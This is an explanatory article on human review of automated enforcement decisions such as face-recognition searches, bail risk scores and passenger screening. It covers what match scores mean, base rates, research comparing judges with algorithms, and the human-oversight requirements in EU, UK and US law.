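# Human review of automated enforcement decisions, and the logs that make it auditable

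## What is a human review gate?

A human review gate is a step at which a named person must approve or reject an automated system's output before anyone acts on it. Police forces, border agencies, immigration authorities and courts now use many such outputs, including lists of faces that resemble a suspect, scores for the risk that a defendant will miss trial, and draft arrest reports. An output that triggers or recommends a coercive measure against a person, such as a stop, an arrest, detention or a refusal of release, is an automated enforcement decision. The term covers cases ranging from software that does nearly everything to software that gives a detective a single lead.

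Two kinds of record let an outsider reconstruct such a decision later. An output log records what a model received and returned, along with the model's version and settings. A decision log records the output, what the reviewer saw and did, the reasons, and the action that followed. A face search in a criminal investigation has all of these parts, in a fixed order.

### From photograph to arrest

The search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that an officer submits, often a still from a surveillance camera. *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition* (Peterson, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes a preparatory step that tries to correct bad lighting or an awkward pose before the search runs. The first entry in the output log is made at this stage, and if someone has edited the picture,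 both the original and the edited version belong in the log.

Software then finds the face in the picture and uses a neural network to turn it into a string of numbers called a template. The database already holds a template for every enrolled photograph, typically a mugshot or driving-licence picture. The software compares the probe's template with the stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. Grother, Ngan and Watson point out in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that templates have no common standard and each developer's network produces its own kind.

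Two settings determine which candidates a face search returns. National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), a British test of a police system, identifies them as the number of top results to return and the threshold, the minimum score a face must reach to appear at all. The system's owner chooses both. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives an example in which one search produces eight scores, from 3.142 down to 0.016. An agency that reviews up to eight candidates sees all of them, but an agency with a threshold of 3.0 sees only the first, because the second scored 2.998.

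The search returns a ranked list of similar faces, called the candidate list. According to Peterson and colleagues, agencies can also choose whether the list appears in ranked order and whether the reviewer sees the scores. The list, the settings and the version of the algorithm complete the output log for this search.

The gate comes between the candidate list and anything an officer does because of it. A reviewer compares the probe with each candidate. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, list the usual conclusions: the pictures show the same person, they show different people, or one of them is too poor to support any decision. Only the reviewer can conclude that they show different people. The software cannot rule anybody out, because a low score can equally come from a bad picture of the same person. Peterson and colleagues describe the ideal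 review as one by a trained facial examiner, whose work a second examiner then checks without knowing the first one's answer. In British retrospective searches, more than one officer typically looks at the candidates, according to the National Physical Laboratory, whose test assumed lists of up to 200 faces. This review produces the first entries in the decision log.

A candidate who passes the gate is a lead, and the two sides of a current Florida lawsuit over a wrongful arrest agree on this point. The sheriff's office that runs the database told reporters that "Facial recognition results are never matches" (WUWF, *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest*), and the plaintiff's lawyer made the same point to CBS News.

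The next element is corroboration, meaning evidence of identity or guilt that does not derive from the system's output, such as phone location data, bank records or fingerprints. *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), the ACLU of Florida complaint that opened the Florida lawsuit, explains the problem with using a photo line-up as corroboration. The software selected the candidate because he looks like the person in the probe, and police picked the other people in the line-up because they look like the candidate. A witness who remembers the real offender will therefore tend to point at the candidate even if he is innocent, so the line-up repeats the search result without adding independent evidence.

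An investigator who thinks there is enough evidence swears an affidavit and applies for an arrest warrant. Other people may read the application before it reaches a magistrate. Jacksonville Beach police, for instance, send all warrant requests to the state attorney's office, WUWF reported. The magistrate then decides whether the facts in the affidavit amount to probable cause. If they do, officers make the arrest. Each step adds to the decision log, which records the evidence the investigator gathered, what the application disclosed about the face search, who approved it, and when officers made the arrest.

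### When the right face is not in the database

A face search with a fixed list length and no threshold returns the most similar faces in the database, however dissimilar they are to the probe image. If the database holds no picture of the person in the probe, every face on the list belongs to somebody else. Grother and colleagues therefore put the false positive rate for such searches at 100%, which no improvement in the algorithm would change.

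At most one person on a list of several can be the right one, so the reviewer's task in an investigation is to find out which person, if any, that is.

A larger database is also more likely to contain someone who closely resembles the person in the probe photograph. In one demonstration, described in slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, the portrait of Mei Ngan, a NIST researcher, was in a gallery with 12 million mugshots, and the team searched with a photograph of her sister. Ten algorithms returned Ngan at rank one. Their scores were weak, so a high threshold might have kept her off the list, but a reviewer working without a threshold would have seen her listed first.

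A threshold allows a face search to return an empty list, which is the correct answer when the person is not in the database. But some true matches score low because the photograph is old or blurred, and a threshold high enough to remove lookalikes also removes some of those matches. Investigators looking for leads often set the threshold at zero and accept the wrong candidates because they expect a person to review them. Grother lists the conditions under which a face search will succeed every time: a recent leading algorithm, a picture of the same person in the database, not too many years between the two pictures, no manipulation, and decent image quality. When police have no idea who the person in the probe image is, they usually cannot check whether the database contains a picture of that person.

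### What a "93% match" means

Florida police arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 after a database flagged him as a "93% match". The number measures how similar two templates are on a scale that the algorithm's developer devised. It does not mean there was a 93% chance that he was the right man, although the phrase sounds that way.

Grother shows how arbitrary the scales are with two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from Idemia scored the pair at 6803.72, and one from Paravision scored it at 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people would score as high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC scored the same pair at 0.562, which was a failed match even though the number is higher than Paravision's. Some products report scores between 0 and 100, so people may read them as percentages, but the choice of range has nothing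 to do with probability.

To get from a score to a probability, one needs two further things. The first is how much more often pictures of the same person reach that score than pictures of different people do. The second is how likely the candidate was to be the right person before the search. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds after the search = odds before the search × (chance of such a score for the same person ÷ chance of such a score for different people)

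Suppose, for illustration, that a threshold lets through nearly every pair of pictures of the same person and only one in a million pairs of different people. The factor in brackets is then about a million. The Florida database held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU of Florida. If exactly one of them shows the man in the probe, the odds that any given image is the right one start at about 1 to 38.5 million, and clearing the threshold raises them to about 1 to 38. About 38 pictures of other people clear the threshold along with his. If he is not in the database, about 38 pictures still clear it, all of them wrong, and their scores can look like those on the first list.

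The score does not account for the base rate, which is the share of people checked who really are the persons sought. A false alert is an output that flags the wrong person. When the base rate is very low, even a system that rarely errs on any single comparison can produce more false alerts than correct ones, because it checks far more people who are not sought than people who are.

Good algorithms can make far fewer than one false match per million comparisons. Grother and colleagues describe a case where one in 400 searches for people not in a gallery of 12 million returned a false positive, or roughly one error in five billion comparisons. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, with about 180,000 filler images and thresholds between 3052 and 3981, all 3,513 searches for enrolled people ranked the right face first, and searches for people who were not enrolled returned nobody. However,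 the photographs were generally good, and the laboratory cautions that scores shift with image quality, so an agency may have to adjust the threshold for its own images.

What a score means also depends on who is in the pictures. A chart in Grother's slides shows that one algorithm, comparing pairs of pictures at a single fixed threshold, falsely matched men aged 20 to 35 at rates from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on where they were born. Very low resolution can also raise the score for pictures of two different people. An officer given only a score of 93 can't account for these effects.

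### Approval, veto and appeal

Agencies can put human review at different points in the process. Under full automation, the system's output takes effect without a person reviewing it first, which Grother's slides call "lights out" operation. This suits systems such as an access gate that opens when a face's match score clears the threshold, where staff step in mainly after a rejection.

A human review gate requires a person to approve the software's recommendation before anyone can stop, arrest or detain someone based on it. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the software's output. It is easy to identify when a tool recommends detention and a judge orders release. It is harder to define when the tool produces a list of candidate faces, because the list doesn't recommend anyone in particular, but rejecting every face on it would be a fair example.

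In a third arrangement, the action goes ahead by default and a person may only stop it or reverse it later. An examiner's check of a watchlist alarm is a gate if it happens before any officer approaches the traveller. If officers hold the traveller during the check, the coercive measure has already begun, and the examiner can only end it.

Review also differs from appeal in its timing. An appeal, or a complaint to a court or oversight body, comes after the measure has taken effect, and the affected person usually has to start it. It can lead to release, a corrected record or compensation. A magistrate who signs a warrant acts before the arrest, as a review gate does, but rules on the officer's application, which may include little about the search that led to it.

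### Other systems that affect liberty

Face searches are one use among several. Live face cameras and number-plate readers compare each passing face or plate with a watchlist and alert officers to apparent matches. Bail and parole scores use facts such as a person's age and criminal record to estimate the risk that they will miss court or offend again. Immigration detention tools recommend whether an agency should hold or release someone while their case is pending. Passenger screening includes checking booking data against watchlists and risk rules, and matching travellers' faces against a gallery of people expected at the airport. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) covers this face matching. Language models draft police reports from sources such as body-camera audio, and an officer is supposed to correct and sign the text before prosecutors and judges rely on it.

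## Why should a person check before the state acts?

Suppose police scan 100,000 faces at a railway station, and 10 of them belong to wanted people. The system finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other 99,990, which produces about 100 false alerts. If officers detained everyone the system flagged without first checking the matches, about 100 of the 109 people detained would not be wanted.

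Now suppose a reviewer looks at each alert first, approves every correct one and lets through 20% of the false ones. Officers detain 29 people, 20 of them wrongly. If the reviewer lets through only 2% of the false alerts, officers detain 11 people, 2 of them wrongly. The formula is:

wrong actions = innocent people scanned × false alert rate × share of false alerts approved

| Share of false alerts approved | Wrong people detained | Wanted people detained | Share of detentions that are wrong |
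|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no review) | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 20% | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| 2% | 2 | 9 | 18% |

Because the three quantities multiply, a tenfold improvement in the reviewer helps as much as a tenfold improvement in the software, and a crowd ten times larger cancels either improvement. The share of people in the crowd who are wanted also matters. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people were wanted, the same system would produce 900 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so most detentions would be right even without a reviewer.

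The table overstates the reviewer's accuracy, because real reviewers also reject some correct alerts. A reviewer who approved 2% of the false alerts but only 6 of the 9 correct ones would spare 98 innocent people from detention and let 3 wanted people go free. Whether sparing the 98 justifies missing the 3 depends on what the wanted people have done and what a detention involves.

### Why the check has to come first

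The plainest reason for a person to check before the state acts is that some harm can't be undone afterwards. Someone wrongly jailed may be released on appeal or compensated, but they can't get back the time they spent in a cell, and they may not get back a job they lost in the meantime.

Another reason to check risk scores before acting on them is that a mistaken detention may never come to light. If a judge jails a defendant because a tool rated him likely to miss trial, he cannot prove that he would have turned up, whereas a man arrested on a false face match can sometimes prove that he was elsewhere. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* explains that people can see when a lenient decision goes wrong but not when a harsh one does, so decision-makers may lean towards harshness. Human reviewers face the same pressure, so this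 is a reason for early review but not evidence that reviewers will do it well.

The law also generally requires a judgement about the individual, and an alert alone provides little evidence about any one person. In the example, each of the 109 people flagged has about an 8% chance of being wanted. That is the rate for the whole group, so an officer who relies on it alone has no more reason to detain one of them than another. A reviewer can look for evidence that distinguishes this person from the rest, such as a scar that appears in only one of the pictures, or a work shift at the time of the crime.

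A human reviewer can consider relevant facts that the software doesn't have. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, represents a tool's prediction as f(X), where X is recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. It represents a judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U is facts about the case that are missing from the data, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness. Human review improves a prediction only if U improves it more than ε worsens it.

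A human reviewer may not predict what someone will do any more accurately than an algorithm. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a long-running study to find out why predictions about people's lives can be surprisingly inaccurate, a problem that affects human experts as well as algorithms. This is a reason to be wary of detaining anyone on a forecast, whoever makes it.

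Finally, someone has to answer for the decision. As *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* points out, a prediction has no effect until a policy or decision rule gives it one. A risk score of 7 does not affect a defendant until an agency decides that 7 means detention. Responsibility therefore lies with the people who wrote that rule and the people who applied it. A human review gate identifies who applied the rule, so a lawyer can ask a named reviewer what she looked at and why she approved the action.

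### Are people any better?

People make these decisions badly too, and the best-known evidence comes from bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict how defendants would behave if released, then simulated using its predictions to decide who went to jail. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed. In another, jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

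Any such study is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by relying on the more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would jail, and the outcomes of those releases help estimate what similar jailed defendants would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team had to try different assumptions.

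The judges' mistakes had a pattern. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from all over the risk range instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so a high-risk person facing a minor charge often went free. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Such a model learns what the judges usually do but leaves out their day-to-day inconsistency, which suggests that the inconsistency made their decisions worse.

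This is a serious but inconclusive objection to assuming that a human check helps, because the gains come from a simulation in which everyone follows the algorithm, and from a more sophisticated algorithm than most courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools in service use older statistical methods, and describe a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, did worse than judges. Its recommendations wrongly treated people as likely reoffenders more often than the judges' own decisions did, and would have imposed cash bail more harshly than necessary. Rambachan reanalysed the data that Kleinberg and colleagues used and found a clear benefit from replacing judges where they made systematic mistakes, but the benefit of replacing every human decision depended on which policy goals one assumed.

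Kleinberg and colleagues also compared an algorithm with judges, whereas a gate combines the two. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a setting closer to a gate, in which bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city saw a tool's recommendation and could depart from it. For each judge, they compared the rate at which released defendants missed court or were rearrested with the rate the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of people. Matching the release rate keeps a judge from looking bad merely for being lenient.

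On average the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The other 10% beat it. In the terms used above, some judges had found useful U, but most had added ε. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, none of which the tool considered, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographics such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

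These results apply more strongly to risk scores than to face matches. Bail judges overrode the tool in both directions, jailing some people it would have released, whereas a reviewer of face matches can only stop an action that the software has prompted. A risk score also forecasts a future event, such as whether a defendant will miss court next month, while a detective can already investigate whether a face match identified the right person.

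How the reviewer checks still matters. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Combining them reduced accuracy where the AI was better than the people and improved it where it was not. If software becomes better than reviewers at comparing faces, a reviewer may add nothing by looking at the same two pictures again, but would still add something by finding out where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

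### One officer's bias and a system's error

A biased officer does harm in the cases he handles. His colleagues may not share the bias, so a suspect who meets a different officer may get a different decision. This inconsistency is unfair in itself. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of randomly assigned asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges. But the inconsistency also means that a second opinion can differ from the first.

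An automated system repeats its errors. If a face algorithm confuses people of one background more often than others, it does so at every camera that runs the same version, and running the search again gives the same wrong answer. In the NIST chart described earlier, false match rates for young men differed roughly 15-fold by place of birth. Under the formula, a gap that large means 15 times as many wrong actions per innocent person scanned in the worst-affected group, unless reviewers reject that group's false alerts far more often, which an ordinary gate does not make them do.

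When an automated system repeats an error, the agency can find it by testing and fix it everywhere at once. But the error is hard for a reviewer to spot because she sees one alert at a time. Twenty false alerts with the same cause may go to twenty different reviewers, each of whom thinks hers is an isolated mistake, so someone has to compare the cases.

### Time and urgency

At five minutes each, reviewing the 109 alerts in the example would take one person about nine hours, and a second independent check would double that. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises an interview in which Ben Green, a professor at the school, said that people who oversee Gmail's spam protection are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. If an agency adds a review step without adding staff, its reviewers will probably approve alerts quickly.

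How much delay matters depends on the use. A detective investigating last month's theft loses very little by spending another day on the evidence. With a live camera, the person may be gone in a minute, so an officer who waits for a thorough check may lose someone dangerous. Even then, there is usually time to compare the two pictures quickly, and an officer can often ask the person a few questions before detaining them. An emergency can justify acting before the check is finished, but it doesn't justify making the same exception for every alert, since most alerts in the example are false.

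### Green's critique of human oversight

Green (2021) makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Drawing on experiments with reviewers, he argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect of them. Because the policies promise a safeguard that does not work, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. When a tool makes a mistake, the vendor and the agency can shift the blame to the front-line staff who were supposed to catch it, even though those staff had no say in choosing the tool and may have had little chance of spotting the mistake.

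Suppose that in the station example the police, reassured by the presence of a reviewer, lower the threshold until the system flags 1 in 100 innocent people, producing about 1,000 false alerts. A reviewer who approves 20% of them causes 200 wrong detentions, twice as many as the original system would have caused with no reviewer. The numbers are invented, but the behaviour is plausible, since investigators already set thresholds at zero because they expect a person to look at the results.

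Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for using "human in the loop" as a reassuring label. They also point to an incentive in European data protection law, where some rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. If an agency puts a person somewhere in the process, those rights may not apply, whatever the person does. To test a claim that a human is in the loop, they ask what effect the person has and what evidence shows it.

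Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and support any human oversight it proposes with empirical evidence. Second, the public would have to review and approve those justifications through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool. In the station example, the police would need to measure what share of false alerts their reviewers approve before the cameras went live. If reviewers approved 20% when everyone had assumed 2%, the plan would be sent back or dropped.

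This deals with repeated errors much better than a human check before each action does, because it evaluates the system across many cases. It also puts responsibility on the people who chose the tool. Its weak point is the evidence it needs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that existing research does not show with confidence which risk tools predict best, or how a tool would perform outside the place where it was studied. An agency would often have to produce its own evidence, and a legislature might approve a poor tool anyway.

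### The case for keeping the gate

Institutional approval of a tool cannot protect a person it wrongly flags. A tool can pass every test and still flag a man who was at work when the crime took place. Someone has to find that out before the arrest, and only a person looking at his case can do it. Green objects to treating human oversight as enough, but he does not propose simply removing it.

Poor performance by reviewers is also not, by itself, a reason to let the system act unchecked. In the station example, even the reviewer who approves 20% of false alerts prevents about 80 wrong detentions, provided the tool and its threshold stay the same. If the remaining 20 are too many, the agency can raise the threshold, require corroboration before any detention, or switch the cameras off.

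## What does the law demand of the reviewer?

European, British and American rules all place a person between an automated output and its effect on someone's liberty, but they differ greatly over what that person must do. Some require a reviewer to examine every alert before anyone acts on it. Others let an agency act first and review the case afterwards. Several American statutes mainly limit what police may do with a face match.

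### When a score counts as the decision

The broadest European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It bars decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person request human intervention and contest the result. So a human reviewer normally has to take part before the decision, but where an exception applies, human review may come only afterwards and only on request.

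Police work mostly falls under the GDPR's companion law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Its Article 11 requires member states to ban solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A state may make exceptions by law if it gives the person at least a right to human intervention. The GDPR covers many immigration and asylum decisions because they are not criminal matters.

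Both rules cover only decisions that are "solely" automated, which creates the incentive Wilson and colleagues described, to add a person just to escape the ban. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in December 2023 with its judgment in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency, scores how likely people are to repay, and banks use the scores when deciding whether to lend.

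Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's note on the case, explains that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". It adds that Article 22 is a ban in principle, so it applies even if the individual never invokes it. A 2023 commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog traces the result to the referring German court's factual finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU also reasoned that people would lose protection if the score were treated as mere preparation for a decision, because the right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision would not apply.

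If a central unit scores travellers and border officers detain nearly everyone with a high score, then under the reasoning in SCHUFA the score is the decision, even though an officer signs each detention form. SCHUFA concerned credit, but Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive is worded very similarly to the provision interpreted in that case, so the reasoning probably applies to police too.

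However, a high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, or approving outputs without examining each case independently. If 95 of every 100 alerts are right, a reviewer who catches every error approves 95, and one who never looks approves 100, so an outsider could barely tell them apart. If only 17 in 100 are right, a careful reviewer approves 17, and a unit that approves 95 has plainly stopped checking. To apply the SCHUFA test fairly, a court would need to know how often the system is right as well as how often officers follow it.

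### Every passenger match, one at a time

*Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a June 2022 CJEU judgment on airline passenger data, gives a much fuller account of what a reviewer must do. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking data to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with databases of wanted people and objects. It can also apply preset criteria meant to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The court upheld the directive but read strict conditions into it. Staff must review every positive match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it to the police.

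European Commission figures before the court showed that, in 2018 and 2019, individual review found at least five of every six people flagged by the software to be wrongly identified. Without that review, the units would have sent those names to police. The figure counts only rejections, so it does not prove that the remaining matches were correct or that reviewers never rejected a real suspect. But it does show people overriding a system on a large scale, which is more encouraging than the evidence from bail. One possible reason is that many false passenger matches are easy to refute. A reviewer can see that two people with the same name have different dates of birth, but has no such simple check when comparing two similar faces.

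The error rate did not make the system unlawful. The court accepted that the software had already helped to identify travellers who posed a risk. It held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check, so a member state whose reviewers approve everything would undermine its legal justification for using the software. The judgment does not specify how many false positives are acceptable, a gap that another commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) criticises.

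For each match, a reviewer must decide whether the facts support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and whether the result is discriminatory. If the facts don't support that suspicion, or the reviewer has reason to believe that the processing discriminates, the unit must not pass the match on. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, so that the outcome doesn't depend on who is on duty. Police may not take an adverse decision based only on the automated result, and where the reviewer disagrees with the software, they must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

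The judgment also limits what software can be used. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, which the court took to exclude self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weights they give them, without human intervention or review. The court also reasoned that if nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, a reviewer has nothing to check and the passenger has little to challenge in court. A model that engineers train once and then freeze does not change its own criteria, so the directive's wording might permit it, but it could still be too opaque to review or challenge.

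This judgment interprets one directive and does not directly govern face searches or risk scores. But the court relied on the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so lawyers can argue on the same grounds that other systems with similar error rates need similar review.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the providers that develop "high-risk" systems and the deployers that use them. High-risk systems include remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing them with a database, and many tools for policing, migration and the courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain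 aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and neglect evidence against it.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of the Act's explicit mention of automation bias. The duty is modest, because Article 14 requires only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of the bias. A reviewer who knows about it can still approve a wrong match at the end of a long shift. The provider could arguably meet this part of its duty with training material and an on-screen warning, but it does not control how many alerts an agency gives each reviewer.

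The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the agency, as deployer, its own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Support could reasonably include enough time and staff, though the article sets no minimum for either.

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a human review gate in the full sense, because the check has to come first. In the station example, a reviewer who approves 20% of false alerts lets through about 20 wrong detentions. If a second reviewer made the same proportion of errors, independently of the first, the two would let through only about 4. But two people looking at the same pair of similar faces will often make the same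 mistake, so the real number would probably be between 4 and 20. In the ideal review that Peterson and colleagues describe, the second reviewer works without knowing the first one's answer, but the rule does not expressly require this.

Many of the people most likely to lose their liberty over a face match may not get this protection, because the two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception needs a basis in law, so an agency cannot decide for itself that a second reviewer costs too much. But a national parliament could remove the requirement for these uses.

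Article 26(10) covers "post-remote" identification, such as a face search through recorded footage. Police who use it in a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. If authorisation is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The person giving the authorisation considers whether police may search, which is a separate question from whether the software found the right person.

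Police do not need this authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The ordinary search that produces a candidate list, in which a detective has a still from a shop camera but no name, would probably qualify for this exemption. With or without authorisation, police may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the search's output.

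None of these AI Act duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, applies them from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as biometrics, policing and migration. Systems already in service by then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force could therefore start using a face search system in November 2027 and run it without the two-person check until August 2030, as long as its design didn't change significantly. The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive apply throughout.

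### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

British police used to work under a rule much like Article 11. Section 49, in *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018), barred them from taking a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that section with new provisions in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, and those provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

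Under the new provisions, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Parliament wrote into the statute what European lawyers have to infer from the word "solely". A person who merely passes on the software's answer no longer takes the decision outside the rule.

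But the ban itself now covers only significant decisions based entirely or partly on "sensitive processing", which includes using biometric data to identify someone. Police may take such a decision without meaningful human involvement only if the law requires or authorises it, or if it rests entirely on data whose use the person has explicitly consented to. The ban therefore still covers a decision based on a face match, but generally not one based on a risk score that uses only age and criminal history.

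When police take a significant decision by solely automated means, they must tell the person affected and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Police can dispense with these safeguards where necessary for purposes such as protecting public security or avoiding prejudice to an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. In these cases the law guarantees human review only after the decision, which may be too late to prevent a wrongful detention. Other legal limits still apply, including the officer's duty to have reasonable grounds for an arrest.

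Ministers can also make regulations declaring what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They could use this power to require more of reviewers, or to classify a fairly limited check as meaningful.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, sets out its expectations in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should assess the decision while her review can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. She should have enough training to understand the system's logic and risks, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. This applies to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Building the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement in the decision. The review has to happen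 before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of the review.

One example in the draft shows how hard the standard is to apply. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But a manager could say they had reviewed the data whether they had asked the employee about a faulty clock or only glanced at the total and signed.

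The guidance is not final. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, expected the final version later in the year, before a statutory code of practice. The ICO's accompanying draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The draft also leaves out police work. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* concerns decisions under the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the general privacy law, so it is directly relevant to a visa refusal, which it lists as a decision with legal effect. Police have separate guidance, ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, but in July 2026 this was under review and still described the rule that Parliament had replaced. A police force can borrow the general draft's criteria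 for what counts as "meaningful", though the ICO did not write them for police work.

The Home Office has proposed a separate law on police use of facial recognition, and consulted on it from December 2025 to February 2026. The law could settle questions that the data protection rules leave open, such as how many people must check a live alert before an officer approaches someone.

### American limits on what a match can justify

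The main instrument for US federal agencies is Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. "Principal basis" is broader than "solely", because an official can take part in a decision and still base it mainly on the output.

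The memorandum gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to put minimum practices in place for high-impact systems, including testing before use, staff training, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for instance if it would seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum does not bind state or local police, who make most American arrests. The White House can replace it without Congress, as it did with a 2024 memorandum.

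Washington State's 2020 facial recognition statute requires "meaningful human review" when state and local agencies use the technology for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It defines this as review by trained people with the authority to alter the decision. The statute also forbids police from using a face match as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland's 2024 statute likewise bars reliance on a match alone and requires additional evidence that police obtained independently.

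A corroboration rule can catch a mistake that a reviewer would miss however long she compared the two faces. But police can easily satisfy a ban on using a match as the "sole basis" with poor evidence, such as a witness's choice from a photo line-up built around the candidate. Maryland's requirement of independent evidence gives a defence lawyer a better argument against such a line-up, because police would have had no reason to include the candidate without the search.

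| Rule | Decisions covered | Must a person review first? | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and Law Enforcement Directive Article 11 | Solely automated decisions with legal or significant effects | Normally yes | A law can authorise automation with safeguards |
| Passenger-records judgment | Every automated passenger match | Yes, before the match goes to police | Applies to one directive |
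| AI Act Article 14(5), from December 2027 | Remote biometric identifications | Yes, by two people | Law can lift it for police, borders, migration and asylum |
| AI Act Article 26(10), from December 2027 | Searches of recorded footage | Output alone cannot justify an adverse decision | Initial identification needs no authorisation |
| UK police rules | Solely automated decisions with adverse effects | Normally yes for sensitive data such as face matches | A law can authorise automation, with review afterwards |
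| M-25-21 | High-impact federal uses | Requires suitable oversight | Written waivers |
| Washington | Face recognition in decisions with significant effects | Requires meaningful review | Covers face recognition only |
| Maryland | Police face matches | Requires independent evidence | Covers face recognition only |

### What meaningful review comes down to

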